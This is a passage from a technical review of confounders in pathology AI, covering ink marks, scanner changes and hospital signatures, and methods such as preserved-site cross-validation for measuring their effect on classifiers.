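This argument is weaker for grading. Slides from the same tumour share a number and often a grade, so a model could lower its training error by memorising numbers. The more aggressive tumours were larger and had more slides each, so memorising their numbers would lower the error more. If anything, this would have lowered the test score, because part of the training would have gone into learning numbers that never appear in the test set.

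The claim about the tiles is hard to accept without a check. The software kept every tile with at least 15% tissue, so up to 85% of a tile could be something else, including writing close to the tissue. Simple tissue detectors can also keep ink. *SliDL* (Berman, Orchard and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software toolbox, shows a slide on which two common detectors did this. Counting the training tiles that contain ink would show whether the claim is right.

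The conclusion that the ink did no harm is probably right for detecting cancer. But the test does not show that the model would work equally well on slides without writing, because every slide in the test set had writing on it and all of them came from the same hospital.

### What happens when researchers add or remove a mark

The clearest measurements come from dermoscopy, the photography of skin through a magnifying instrument. Surgeons often mark a suspicious spot with violet ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested how this ink affects the performance of a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019). They photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) before and after drawing on the skin, then cropped the marked photographs so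 that only the lesion remained.

| Photographs | Melanomas found (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink lowered specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, more than tripling the false alarms. Differences between patients cannot explain this, because the same lesions appear in both sets. The AUC fell much less, which means that much of the drop in performance came from ink raising the scores of harmless moles above a fixed threshold.

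Winkler and colleagues suggest that the classifier had seen more markings on melanomas than on moles during training, which would make the ink a shortcut. They did not confirm this by changing the training data. The good result after cropping fits the explanation, but cropping also removed other surroundings and made the lesion fill more of the picture, which may be why the classifier did even better on the cropped photographs than on the unmarked ones.

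*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) links the effect more closely to the training data. In the public collection of skin images it used, 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) contained a coloured patch, a kind of colour chart lying next to the lesion, but none of the 2,506 malignant images did. A classifier trained on this collection could therefore use the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless.

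The researchers first used a generative network to paint skin over the patches in benign test images (inpainting). Specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788, so the classifier still recognised most of these lesions as benign from the skin alone. The researchers then pasted patches into 361 malignant images, leaving the lesions visible. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the classifier detected, fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

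Nauta and colleagues tested whether the pasted patches caused the large drops in probability only by covering useful skin. When they filled the same areas with artificial skin instead, the large drops did not occur, so the patches themselves were responsible.

They also trained a new classifier on images from which they had removed the patches. It performed about as well as the old one overall, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them. When the researchers pasted in patches, the new classifier's sensitivity still fell, from 0.839 to 0.512. Its training images contained no patches, so it could not have learned to associate them with benign cases. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar object made its predictions unreliable. This suggests that a mark can do harm even when a model has not learned to use it as a shortcut, and that removing marks from the training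 data does not fully protect a model from them.

The size of these effects may not carry over to pathology. A skin classifier typically gets the whole photograph, including the ink or the patch. A pathology pipeline first discards most of the background, which may remove marks on bare glass. But multiple-instance learning can give a few inked tiles most of the weight for a whole slide, so any marks that remain could have a large effect relative to their area.

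Pathology researchers rely on the skin results. Lucassen and colleagues warn that ink could bias models that detect tumours, and they cite the skin study by Winkler and colleagues as evidence that models learn such correlations. Berman and colleagues warn that a model may simply learn to recognise pen marks on cancer slides, but they give this as a reason for their software, not as a finding. Researchers could easily run an experiment like the skin study on glass slides by scanning them with ink, wiping off the ink and scanning them again.

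### Rulers, labels and other reference marks

People also add things to images to show scale, colour or identity, such as the coloured patches and rulers in the skin collection. Nauta and colleagues noticed a few images in which painting over ruler markings lowered the predicted probability of cancer. Rulers were more common beside malignant lesions in that collection, so the classifier may have learned this association too. But the researchers found these cases by looking through outliers, and did not measure the effect of rulers separately.

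Whole-slide images seldom need a scale bar, because the file usually records the pixel size. Scale bars are more likely in pictures exported from viewing software for a lecture or an article. They could mislead a model trained on such pictures if, for example, the tumours tend to appear at a higher magnification than the healthy tissue. Colour charts are also rare in whole-slide images, because laboratories that calibrate a scanner's colours do so with a slide separate from the patient's.

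Unless it is removed, a slide's label can reveal which laboratory the slide came from through its layout or typeface, even if it contains nothing about the diagnosis. Hellmann and colleagues cropped a bar code and a handwritten label out of their scans by hand, and Yacob and colleagues removed the labels from their files with software. Some scanners also add their own boxes or text to the overview image.

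Control tissue could cause a different problem. When laboratories stain for a particular protein, they often mount tissue known to contain it on the same slide, to check that the stain worked. A pipeline that collects all the tissue on the slide will include this control with the patient's tissue. If the control is a tumour, a slide from a healthy patient will contain real tumour tiles. A model could also learn to predict cancer from the presence of control tissue, if a hospital orders the stain mainly when it already suspects cancer.

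In cytology, which examines loose cells instead of slices of tissue, the person who screens a slide may put an ink dot next to each suspicious cell for the pathologist to check. The dots therefore tend to appear near abnormal cells, just as outlines tend to appear around tumours. The concerns about control tissue and cytology dots are based on reasoning from laboratory practice, and the skin studies do not show how large these effects would be.

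### Can software remove the ink?

A simple method makes use of the unusual colour of H&E-stained tissue. Pink and purple contain more red than green and also more blue than green, which is not true of most pens. Schreiber, Soilleux and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Artefact Removal and H&E-Stained Tissue Segmentation*, therefore compute for each pixel

T = max(R − G, 0) × max(B − G, 0)

where R, G and B are the red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 1. A pinkish tissue pixel with the values 0.80, 0.50 and 0.70 gets T = 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. A blue ink pixel with 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 gets 0, because it has less red than green. Black and grey pixels get 0 as well, since their three values are equal. An automatic threshold on T then separates the tissue from everything else.

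The researchers tested this method on 30 slides of small-bowel biopsies with conspicuous artefacts. It removed all of the artefacts on 29 slides, while the usual brightness threshold did not remove them on any. Only 15 of the slides had pen marks, and the other 15 had scanning artefacts. The single failure was on a slide with pink pen, so the method succeeded on 14 of the 15 slides with pen marks. With so few slides, the true failure rate for pen marks could be anywhere from almost zero to about 30%. A single observer judged the results, and the researchers had picked the slides by hand to cover many types and colours of artefact.

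A pink pen pixel with the values 0.95, 0.45 and 0.70 gets T = 0.125, which is higher than the value for the tissue pixel in the example, so no threshold on T can remove this ink and keep the tissue. A laboratory that uses pink or purple pens needs to change either the method or the pens.

Neural networks can also use the shape and texture of a mark. Maleki and colleagues trained several on inked slides from TCGA, and the best reached an F1 of 0.945, compared with 0.731 for a colour-threshold method. They split the tiles at random, though, so parts of the same pen stroke could appear in both the training and test sets. The score would probably be lower on slides from a new hospital.

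Lucassen and colleagues split their 200 skin slides by patient. On the eight test slides with ink, their network's average Dice score was 0.912. It also detected ink on 8 of the 32 test slides that had none. Five of these false detections covered only around 100 pixels at low magnification, while every real mark covered more than 10,000. In the other three, the network clearly mistook a large dust particle, a printed symbol and a patch of thick outer skin, of the kind found on palms and soles, for ink. Removing dust or a symbol does no harm, but removing the skin would lose some of the patient's tissue, and this might happen repeatedly on slides from palms and soles.

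Once software has found the ink, it can exclude the area or try to restore the tissue underneath. Schreiber and colleagues exclude it, which loses any tissue under the ink but adds no false tissue. Maleki and colleagues mention earlier work in which a generative network reconstructed the tissue. The result may look convincing, but where the ink was opaque, the reconstructed cells are a guess, so a diagnosis should not rest on that area.

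Filling in the inked areas can also give a model a new cue. If most of the ink was on cancer slides, most of the artificial tissue will be there too, and a model may learn to recognise it. Nauta and colleagues raise this problem for their own method, and they checked how inpainting affected their classifiers by filling random areas in images that had never contained a patch. The original classifier's sensitivity fell only from 0.902 to 0.870, and the retrained one behaved similarly, so they found little sign that the retrained classifier used inpainting as a cue. They caution that a more sophisticated model might. Generative networks can also leave visible traces on pathology images. Ji and colleagues used one to adjust colours and found that it sometimes produced artefacts in the blank background.

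Leaving out marked areas is safer, but a model can still learn from the gaps. If a model simply takes a weighted average of tiles, a few missing ones make little difference. But Yacob and colleagues' model links each tile to its neighbours, so a missing strip of tissue would change the structure it analyses. If the missing strips are mostly next to tumours, the model could learn to associate the gaps with tumours.

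Nauta and colleagues suggest also inpainting random areas of images that never had a mark, so that inpainting is no longer associated with one diagnosis. Adding random gaps should work the same way for images where marks were replaced with gaps. In both cases, the random areas have to resemble the areas where marks were removed in size, shape and distance from the tissue. If the glass slides still exist, it is simpler to wipe them clean and scan them again.

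## What does a change of scanner alone do to a model?

A new scanner changes every image that a laboratory produces, whereas pen ink appears on only some slides. The change often shifts scores past a fixed threshold, as described earlier, but the size of the shift varies greatly between models.

### Scanning the same slide on several scanners

A comparison between hospitals can't isolate the scanner's effect, because hospitals also differ in their patients and stains. The model in *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) predicts how tissue was fixed. It was right for 89% of test slides from the Technical University of Munich, scanned on a Leica device, but for only 56% from Augsburg (Philips scanner) and 50% from Regensburg (3DHISTECH). The study attributes the lower accuracy to the scanners. That may be correct, since accuracy was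 still 81% on TCGA slides from a different model of Leica scanner, but the Augsburg and Regensburg slides also came from other laboratories.

To isolate the effect of the scanner, researchers can scan each glass slide on every device. For *SCORPION* (2025), researchers scanned 48 slides on five scanners, aligned the five images of each slide with software, and cropped the same ten regions, each 0.8 mm wide, from all five, giving 480 regions in five versions each. The tissue and stain are the same in every version, so the differences must come from scanning, apart from small alignment errors and any dust or fading between scans.

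Even this design compares individual scanners, which may not be typical of their make and model. *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading* compared scans of the same slides and found that one scanner's images were out of focus because of a faulty part and poor maintenance.

### Mitosis detection from 2021 to 2026

Pathologists count dividing cells, called mitotic figures, to judge how fast a tumour is growing. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, tested how well software finds these cells in images from an unfamiliar scanner. The data covered 200 breast tumours from one Dutch hospital, with 50 scanned on each of four scanners. Experts had labelled the mitotic figures in images from three of the scanners, and Aubreville trained a standard detector on each scanner's labelled images.

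The measure was F1,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of mitotic figures found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number missed. A detector that finds 60 out of 100 and raises 20 false alarms gets 120/(120 + 20 + 40) = 0.67. The formula ignores the many ordinary cells that the detector correctly leaves alone.

| Training scanner | F1 on Hamamatsu XR | F1 on Aperio CS2 | F1 on Hamamatsu S360 |
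|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | 0.578 | 0.138 | 0.190 |
| Aperio CS2 | 0.390 | 0.751 | 0.433 |
| Hamamatsu S360 | 0.432 | 0.574 | 0.721 |

The detectors' F1 averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and about half that when the training images all came from one other scanner. The abstract gives the lower average as 0.325, but the results section gives 0.359, which matches the average of the six values in the table.

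Each scanner had its own 50 tumours, so the slides differed between scanners. Harder test cases can't explain the losses, because each column of the table uses a single set of test images, and the detector trained on the matching scanner did best in all three columns. The training tumours did differ, but *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers had assigned tumours to scanners at random, which leaves only chance differences. The scanner is therefore the most likely cause, although ten test images per scanner are too few for precise estimates.

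Aubreville also trained a classifier to recognise the scanner from the detector's internal features. Its error was about 9%, but its ability to separate two scanners had almost no correlation with the detector's F1 score (a correlation of 0.039). A model can therefore carry a lot of information about the scanner without performing correspondingly worse.

The 2022 paper describes a competition in which teams could train their programs on images from several scanners. The test set had images of 80 new tumours from four scanners, two of which were not in the training data. The winning program reached an F1 of 0.748, so the 2021 losses were not inevitable.

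In November 2026, Gao and colleagues reused the images from the three labelled scanners, training on two scanners and testing on the third. The task was to classify cells that experts had already marked, which is easier than searching a whole image, so the F1 values are not comparable with those from 2021.

The study tested whether small networks can keep the robustness of large ones. Foundation models classify these cells well in images from new scanners but are slow, so developers use distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a large one (the teacher). The table shows F1 on the unseen scanner for two kinds of student distilled from the foundation model H-optimus-0.

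| Version | ResNet-18 student | ConvNeXt-T student |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a teacher | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| Distilled | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| Distilled, scores corrected | 0.762 | 0.801 |
| Distilled, internal statistics updated and scores corrected | 0.777 | Not applicable |
| Distilled, retrained with images from the new scanner | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| Teacher | 0.814 | 0.814 |

Distillation barely helped the ResNet-18 student, and the gain of 0.014 could be chance. Its AUC did improve, from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on which of four teacher models was used. The student ranked cells better, but its threshold was poorly placed for the scores it produced.

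Gao and colleagues chose the score correction, the single number added to all log-odds, so that the student's predictions matched the teacher's on unlabelled images from the new scanner. Five images were nearly enough. ResNet-18 also stores averages from training that it uses to rescale its internal signals, and recalculating these on the new images helped further. Retraining gave the best result for both students. For ResNet-18, most of that gain came from training on the new images, since retraining without a foundation model already reached 0.769.

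The repaired students recovered 75% (ResNet-18) and 88% (ConvNeXt-T) of the teacher's advantage over a student trained without a teacher. But the score correction depends on a good teacher. It did little for students of UNI, a foundation model whose own threshold was poor.

### The same 384 slides on five scanners

Differences between cases cannot explain the results of the five-scanner study by Thiringer and colleagues. The slides came from one Stockholm hospital, and the scanners were two Grundium models, a Philips, and two Hamamatsu devices of the same model. The researchers tested 13 foundation models and, for comparison, a network trained on ordinary photographs.

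The researchers averaged the tile embeddings of each scan into one slide embedding. For each slide on one scanner, they then checked whether the closest embedding from another scanner belonged to the same slide. Between the Grundium Ocus20 and the Philips, it did for 81.8% of slides with the foundation model CONCHv1.5, but for only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Matching between the two Hamamatsu devices was nearly perfect for every encoder, so the mismatches elsewhere came from differences between scanner models, not random variation between scans. The foundation model Virchow still produced slightly separate embeddings for the two Hamamatsu devices.

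Four other measures were how far apart two scans of one slide were, whether similar slides stayed similar on another scanner, how widely each scanner's embeddings were spread, and how many near neighbours a slide kept across all five scanners. One measure is not enough. For example, the network trained on photographs put scans of the same slide closest together, but only because it put all slides close together, and it was poor at matching them. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which also learned from image captions, did well on every measure. Larger and newer models were not reliably more robust.

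The researchers then trained downstream models on breast-cancer slides from TCGA and tested them on images from all five scanners. Three tasks were to predict whether a tumour had each of the proteins ER, PR and HER2, which guide treatment. The other two were to tell grade 1 from grade 3 and to tell all three grades apart. They trained each model ten times on different random selections of the slides.

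The AUC was largely stable across scanners, although most encoders did somewhat worse at grading on the Ocus20. The models' decisions were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues treated the five scanners as raters of the same slide and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER. High agreement does not imply accuracy, and the most consistent encoders were not the most accurate. Only 8.8% of the tumours were HER2-positive, so a poor model could reach high agreement on HER2 by nearly always predicting a negative.

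The researchers call the shift in probabilities between scanners a calibration problem, but they did not measure calibration directly, because they compared the scanners with each other and not with the patients' true status. The shift still affects calibration. The same slides contain the same share of positive cases on every scanner, so if the average probability differs between two scanners, it can match that share on at most one of them.

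### Why the AUC can hide the problem

An example with invented scores shows how a model can keep a perfect AUC and still miss cancers. Five slides contain cancer and five do not, and the model calls a slide positive if its score is at least 0.5. A new scanner lowers every score by 0.10.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of cancer slides | 0.55, 0.58, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.48, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 |
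| Scores of benign slides | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.42, 0.48 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.20, 0.32, 0.38 |
| AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cancers detected | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| False alarms | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Average score | 0.498 | 0.398 |

On both scanners, each of the five cancer slides scores higher than each of the five benign slides. But on the new scanner two cancers fall below the threshold of 0.5, so sensitivity drops from 100% to 60% and F1 from 1.0 to 0.75. The average score is close to the true share of cancers (0.5) on the old scanner but too low on the new one. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would restore every decision. If the new scanner had raised the scores by 0.10 instead, the model would have found all the cancers but flagged two benign slides.

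A laboratory that used both scanners and pooled the results would see a slight drop in AUC, to 0.985, because one cancer from the new scanner (0.45) scores below a benign slide from the old one (0.48) and another ties with that benign slide. Reporting the AUC for each scanner separately would hide even this small drop.

Embeddings offer a possible explanation for why scores shift together. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted the embeddings of 225 tiles from a colorectal cancer on seven scanners, with the stain held constant. The cloud of points kept a similar shape from scanner to scanner and mostly just moved. Suppose that a new scanner adds the same vector d to every tile embedding. Because the tile weights add up to 1, the pooled embedding z becomes z + d if those weights stay the same. A linear classifier with weights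 w and constant b then computes

log-odds = w·(z + d) + b = (w·z + b) + w·d

The extra term w·d is the same for every slide, so it shifts every score equally without changing the ranking. Unlike in the invented example, the probabilities would not all change by exactly the same amount, but the shift would still not show up in the AUC.

Real scanners only approximate this. The two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in the embeddings, and the weights may change along with the tiles. Filiot and colleagues conclude from a further experiment that correcting the finished embeddings could reduce the shift but not remove it.

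### Some models barely react to a new scanner

Some models give nearly the same results after a change of scanner. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* tested software that looks for microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some colorectal cancers. On the same slides, the software's AUC was 0.88 with both scanners, and its scores from the two scanners had a correlation of 0.98. Correlation does not detect a constant shift, but the scores also differed by only 0.01 on average. Two other approaches had correlations of just 0.82 and 0.70 on these slides, so the effect of changing scanners also depends on the model.

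Prostate grading can be stable too. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three models graded the same slides on three scanners. Each model's average agreement between scanners was between 0.905 and 0.956, measured with a kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Most slides got the same grade on every scanner, and most of the others moved by one step, which can still matter if it crosses a treatment boundary. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports average Dice scores of 82.9% to 84.6% for outlining tumours on five scanners.

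Other reassuring results are weaker evidence because they rely on the AUC alone, which can stay the same even when a model's scores shift. *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* found average AUCs of 0.748 and 0.756 on two scanners with one encoder, and 0.751 and 0.755 with another.

A new scanner can also raise a model's AUC. *Preparing Data for Artificial Intelligence in Pathology with Clinical-Grade Performance*, a review, cites a case in which the AUC rose by 5% after a laboratory rescanned its prostate slides on a Philips device.

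### Which properties of the scanner matter?

Two scanners usually differ in colour, sharpness, resolution and software, so even a comparison on the same slides seldom shows which difference made the model perform worse.

Of the differences between scanners, colour has the most evidence of affecting models. In *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019), tumour classifiers lost an average of 21.7 percentage points of accuracy on data from two other scanners. Randomly varying the colours during training reduced the loss to 4.75 points. Each scanner had a different dataset, though, so staining may have caused some of the colour difference. Ji and colleagues corrected only the scanners' colours, which raised agreement with pathologists' prostate grades from 0.354 to 0.738 at one hospital but only from 0.423 to 0.452 at another.

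A scanner's software can matter more than its optics. Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset*, scanned 44 skin tumours from dogs on five scanners. For each scanner, they trained a network to outline tumour, other tissue and background. The score was intersection over union, which is the area where the network's outline and the reference outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Every network scored between 0.82 and 0.86 on its own scanner. On other scanners, the networks trained on the Aperio CS2 and the Hamamatsu S210 lost at most 0.08 and 0.12 respectively, but the one trained on the 3DHISTECH scanner lost up to 0.38.

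To save time, the 3DHISTECH scanner sets everything outside a box around the tissue to pure white, which also removes dust. The network trained on its images misclassified much of the background on the other scanners, probably because it had learned the shortcut that background is pure white. Wilm and colleagues note that the images otherwise resembled those of the CS2, and the network trained on CS2 images did well on other scanners. The images were similar in sharpness and contrast, but the average blue value of the tissue was 212 out of 255 on the 3DHISTECH scanner and 172 on the CS2, so colour may also have contributed.

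Low contrast seems to have done little harm to performance on these tumours. The Aperio GT 450 had a contrast of 0.53, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for the other four scanners. In an earlier experiment on the same collection, reported in *Mind the Gap* (Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues, 2022), a network trained only on CS2 images scored 0.84 on the GT 450 and 0.76 on the CS2 itself. The researchers suspect that some scanners' colours, contrast or sharpness make tumours easier to outline. But the 2023 CS2 network scored at least 0.82 on its own scanner, so the 0.76 may partly reflect how they trained the earlier network.

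Both experiments used images at 4 microns per pixel, about sixteen times coarser than the original scans, so they provide little evidence about the fine detail that mitosis detection needs. Aubreville and colleagues show that the Hamamatsu XR and S360 differ in depth of field as well as colour, which may help explain why detectors transferred poorly between two scanners from the same manufacturer.

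Thiringer and colleagues resized all tiles to 0.435 microns per pixel, so pixel size can't explain the shifts they found. But resizing cannot restore detail that a lens never resolved. Grading was weakest on the Ocus20, the only scanner limited to 20×. Lower resolution would fit that result, but colour may equally explain it. The scanners also differed in sharpness. The researchers left blurry tiles in the test slides because a blur filter would have removed different amounts of tissue depending on the scanner. They did not measure how much the blur affected predictions.

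Compression is easier to isolate, since software can compress a single scan in several ways. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) did this and compared the embeddings from three foundation models before and after compression. One neural-network method kept the embeddings closer to the originals than JPEG did, in half the storage space. The choice of compression therefore affects what a downstream model receives, but the comparison does not show whether any diagnosis would change.

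## Can a model recognise the hospital a slide came from, and does it use that?

Models can easily recognise which hospital a slide came from, but showing that their predictions depend on this is harder. The scanner accounts for only part of the site signature, the set of features that identifies the hospital. Hospitals also treat different patients, so part of the signature may reflect real differences in disease.

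### How easily models recognise the site

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six kinds of cancer. For each cancer, they trained a network to predict which institution had submitted a slide. A pathologist had outlined the tumour on every slide to keep ink and other artefacts out of the analysis. The average AUC for separating one site from all the others ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear-cell kidney cancer.

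The researchers then tried to hide the signature by converting the images to greyscale and by using stain normalisation, software that recolours an image to match a reference slide. The average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer with every method. Randomly varying the colours during training (augmentation) did not prevent recognition either.

Differences in texture may explain why a model can still recognise which hospital a slide came from after stain normalisation. Howard and colleagues measured texture by counting how often pixels of given brightness levels lie next to each other. Stain normalisation reduced some of the colour differences between hospitals but had little effect on the differences in texture. Focus and compression affect texture, but so does the tumour itself, so software that evens out texture could also remove information about the tumour.

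A network's embeddings can reveal which hospital a slide came from even if the network wasn't trained to recognise hospitals. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks with the same architecture, using 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 institutions. DenseNet had been trained on everyday photographs, and KimiaNet on TCGA slides labelled with 30 cancer types. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict the institution from each network's embeddings. For the 24 institutions with the most slides, it was right 70% of the time with DenseNet and 86% with KimiaNet. Guessing among 24 equally common institutions would be right about 4% of the time. For the institutions with fewer slides, the classifier was right 53% of the time with DenseNet and 75% with KimiaNet.

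The researchers suspect that KimiaNet learned to recognise institutions as a shortcut to the cancer type, since 57 of the 141 institutions supplied only one type. KimiaNet might also have been better at identifying institutions only because it recognised the cancer types and some institutions supply few of them, but it kept its advantage within every cancer type, which counts against this explanation. Training on any pathology images might also make a network better at representing stain and texture, and the comparison can't exclude that. It therefore shows that KimiaNet's embeddings encode the site, but not that KimiaNet uses the site to classify cancers.

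The signature seems to affect image search, in which software looks for the slides most similar to a given one. Dehkharghanian and colleagues searched among 40 prostate-cancer slides, 10 of them from the University of Pittsburgh. For those 10, the software returned 50 results, of which 43 were also from Pittsburgh, when about 12 would be expected by chance.

### Scanner, laboratory, year and age

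TCGA slides differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to tell which differences let a model recognise the site. Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, made narrower comparisons using 427 melanoma slides from five German institutes, one slide per patient. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class.

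| Prediction | Slides used | Balanced accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two scanners | 54 slides from one institute, each scanned twice | 100% | 50% |
| Which of four institutes | 231 slides, all scanned on the same type of scanner | 97.9% | 25% |
| Patient aged 48 or under, or over 78 | One institute | 87.5% | 50% |
| Which of two preparation years, two years apart | Two institutes, tested separately | 56.1% to 83.5% | 50% |

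The paper's abstract gives the 100% as the result for slide origin, but the results table shows that it belongs to the scanner.

Only scanning can explain the scanner result. Schmitt and colleagues rule out scanning as the cause of the differences between institutes and conclude that slide preparation in the laboratories most likely caused them. That is plausible, but the institutes also had different patients, and the age result shows that the network could detect something about the patient.

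The results for the preparation year are the least certain. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals from five training runs, which leaves out most of the uncertainty from having few slides. They suspect that the year is easier to recognise when a laboratory has changed its procedure between years, for example by introducing a new staining protocol.

### Why the site is worth knowing

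Recognising the hospital helps a model only where hospitals have different mixes of patients, as they do in TCGA. Howard and colleagues compared sites that had submitted at least 20 slides. For breast cancer, the sites differed in their patients' age and ancestry, in hormone receptors and *TP53* mutations, and in how many patients got worse within three years. Most patients got worse in that time at only two sites. Tumour stage varied by site in all six cancers they studied.

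The same problem can arise outside TCGA. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for a study of prostate biopsies, notes that patients were selected differently for each of its cohorts, so cancer grade correlates with site and scanner.

*AI-Based Prognostic Risk Stratification of Adult-Type Diffuse Glioma Patients from H&E-Stained Slides* found that one institution's brain tumour slides formed a tight cluster with every foundation model, and that the model predicted long survival for most of them. Their staining differed markedly from the other slides. Patients from this institution were in both the training and the test data, so the model may have predicted survival partly from the stain. The study did not test the model with the institution held out.

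### Preserved-site cross-validation

Cross-validation splits the data into parts, called folds, that take turns as the test set. If researchers assign patients to folds at random, most sites end up in both the training and the test data. Howard and colleagues propose preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps all patients from a site in the same fold.

In this invented example, 180 patients from six sites either have a mutation or don't.

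| Site | With mutation | Without mutation | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 18 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 22 | 2 |
| E | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| F | 5 | 25 | 3 |

Suppose a model can recognise every site but can't detect the mutation itself. It can still score each patient by the mutation rate at their site, which is 60% at site A and 7% at site B. With random folds, this gives an AUC of about 0.74, which could be mistaken for a promising result. With preserved sites, the model never trains on patients from the sites it is tested on, so it can't learn those sites' mutation rates, and its AUC should be close to 0.5.

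The procedure has four steps:

1. Count the patients with each label at each site.
2. Assign whole sites to folds so that every fold has a similar number of patients with each label.
3. Train on two folds, test on the third, rotate, and average the three AUCs.
4. Do the same with ordinary folds and compare the results.

The second step takes some care. If sites A and E shared a fold, it would contain 33 patients with the mutation, while a fold with B and F would contain only 7. Howard and colleagues choose the assignment that minimises

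error = Σ (n − N/k)²

where n is the number of patients with a given label in a given fold, N is the total number with that label, and k is the number of folds. The sum runs over all labels and folds, and each site must go into exactly one fold. In the example, the targets are 60/3 = 20 patients with the mutation and 120/3 = 40 without it. The assignment in the table meets both targets in every fold, so its error is 0. Putting A with E, C with D, and B with F gives an error of 4 × 13² = 676.

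Six sites are few enough to check every combination by hand or with a short script. Howard and colleagues had a much larger collection, so they used optimisation software. The software found a perfect balance for 32 of 58 prediction tasks. In seven tasks, at least one fold missed an even split by more than ten patients for some label. All seven concerned colorectal cancer, which had fewer sites.

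No assignment of sites to folds can balance the labels if one site supplies nearly all the patients with one label. Suppose 55 of the 60 patients with a mutation came from site A. When A is in the test fold, the model has at most 5 examples of the mutation to learn from, so it will probably do badly even if it doesn't use a shortcut. When A is in the training data, each test fold has at most 5 patients with the mutation. The only real solution is to find more patients with the mutation at other sites.

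In Howard and colleagues' study of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer, one organisation supplied most of the samples with a known result, so a single fold held more than three-quarters of the patients when sites were kept apart. Performance did not fall significantly, which fits with the well-known visible signs of this feature in the tissue. *Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer* found that predictions of the same feature got weaker but remained useful when sites were kept apart.

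*Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (Chowdhury and Kamal, 2026) reports an extreme case, using gene-activity data instead of images to classify 33 cancer types in TCGA. All the leukaemia samples came from a single site, so when the training and test data came from different sites, the model had no leukaemia to train on. The share of leukaemias it recognised fell from 100% to zero because of this missing training data, so the drop is not evidence for or against the use of shortcuts.

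### How much accuracy fell

Howard and colleagues compared ordinary and preserved-site cross-validation on all 58 tasks. Keeping sites apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. The networks had performed better than chance on 56 tasks with ordinary folds. The AUC fell for 51 of these when sites were kept apart, and performance on 20 was no longer distinguishable from chance.

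| Cancer | Predicted feature | AUC, ordinary folds | AUC, sites kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Genetic ancestry | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Colorectal | Genetic ancestry | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Head and neck | *RHOA* mutation | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Squamous lung | *ALK* fusion, a gene rearrangement | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Squamous lung | No progression within three years | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Colorectal | Mucus-producing tumour type | 0.788 | 0.712 |

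Predictions were most stable for features with an established link to how the tissue looks. They barely changed for breast-cancer type (lobular or ductal), oestrogen receptor status and kidney-tumour grade. Many mutations also remained predictable, including *TP53* in several cancers.

Some of the large drops are less certain than they look. An AUC of 0.404 means the model tended to rank patients the wrong way round, which can happen by chance when few patients have the feature. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that some of the genetic changes were rare. The prediction of progression in squamous lung cancer was poor to begin with, so there was little accuracy to lose.

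Stain normalisation and augmentation did not solve the problem. The AUC still fell for about 85% to 89% of the predictable features, depending on the method. The share that became undetectable was somewhat smaller, at 17.5% to 26.8%.

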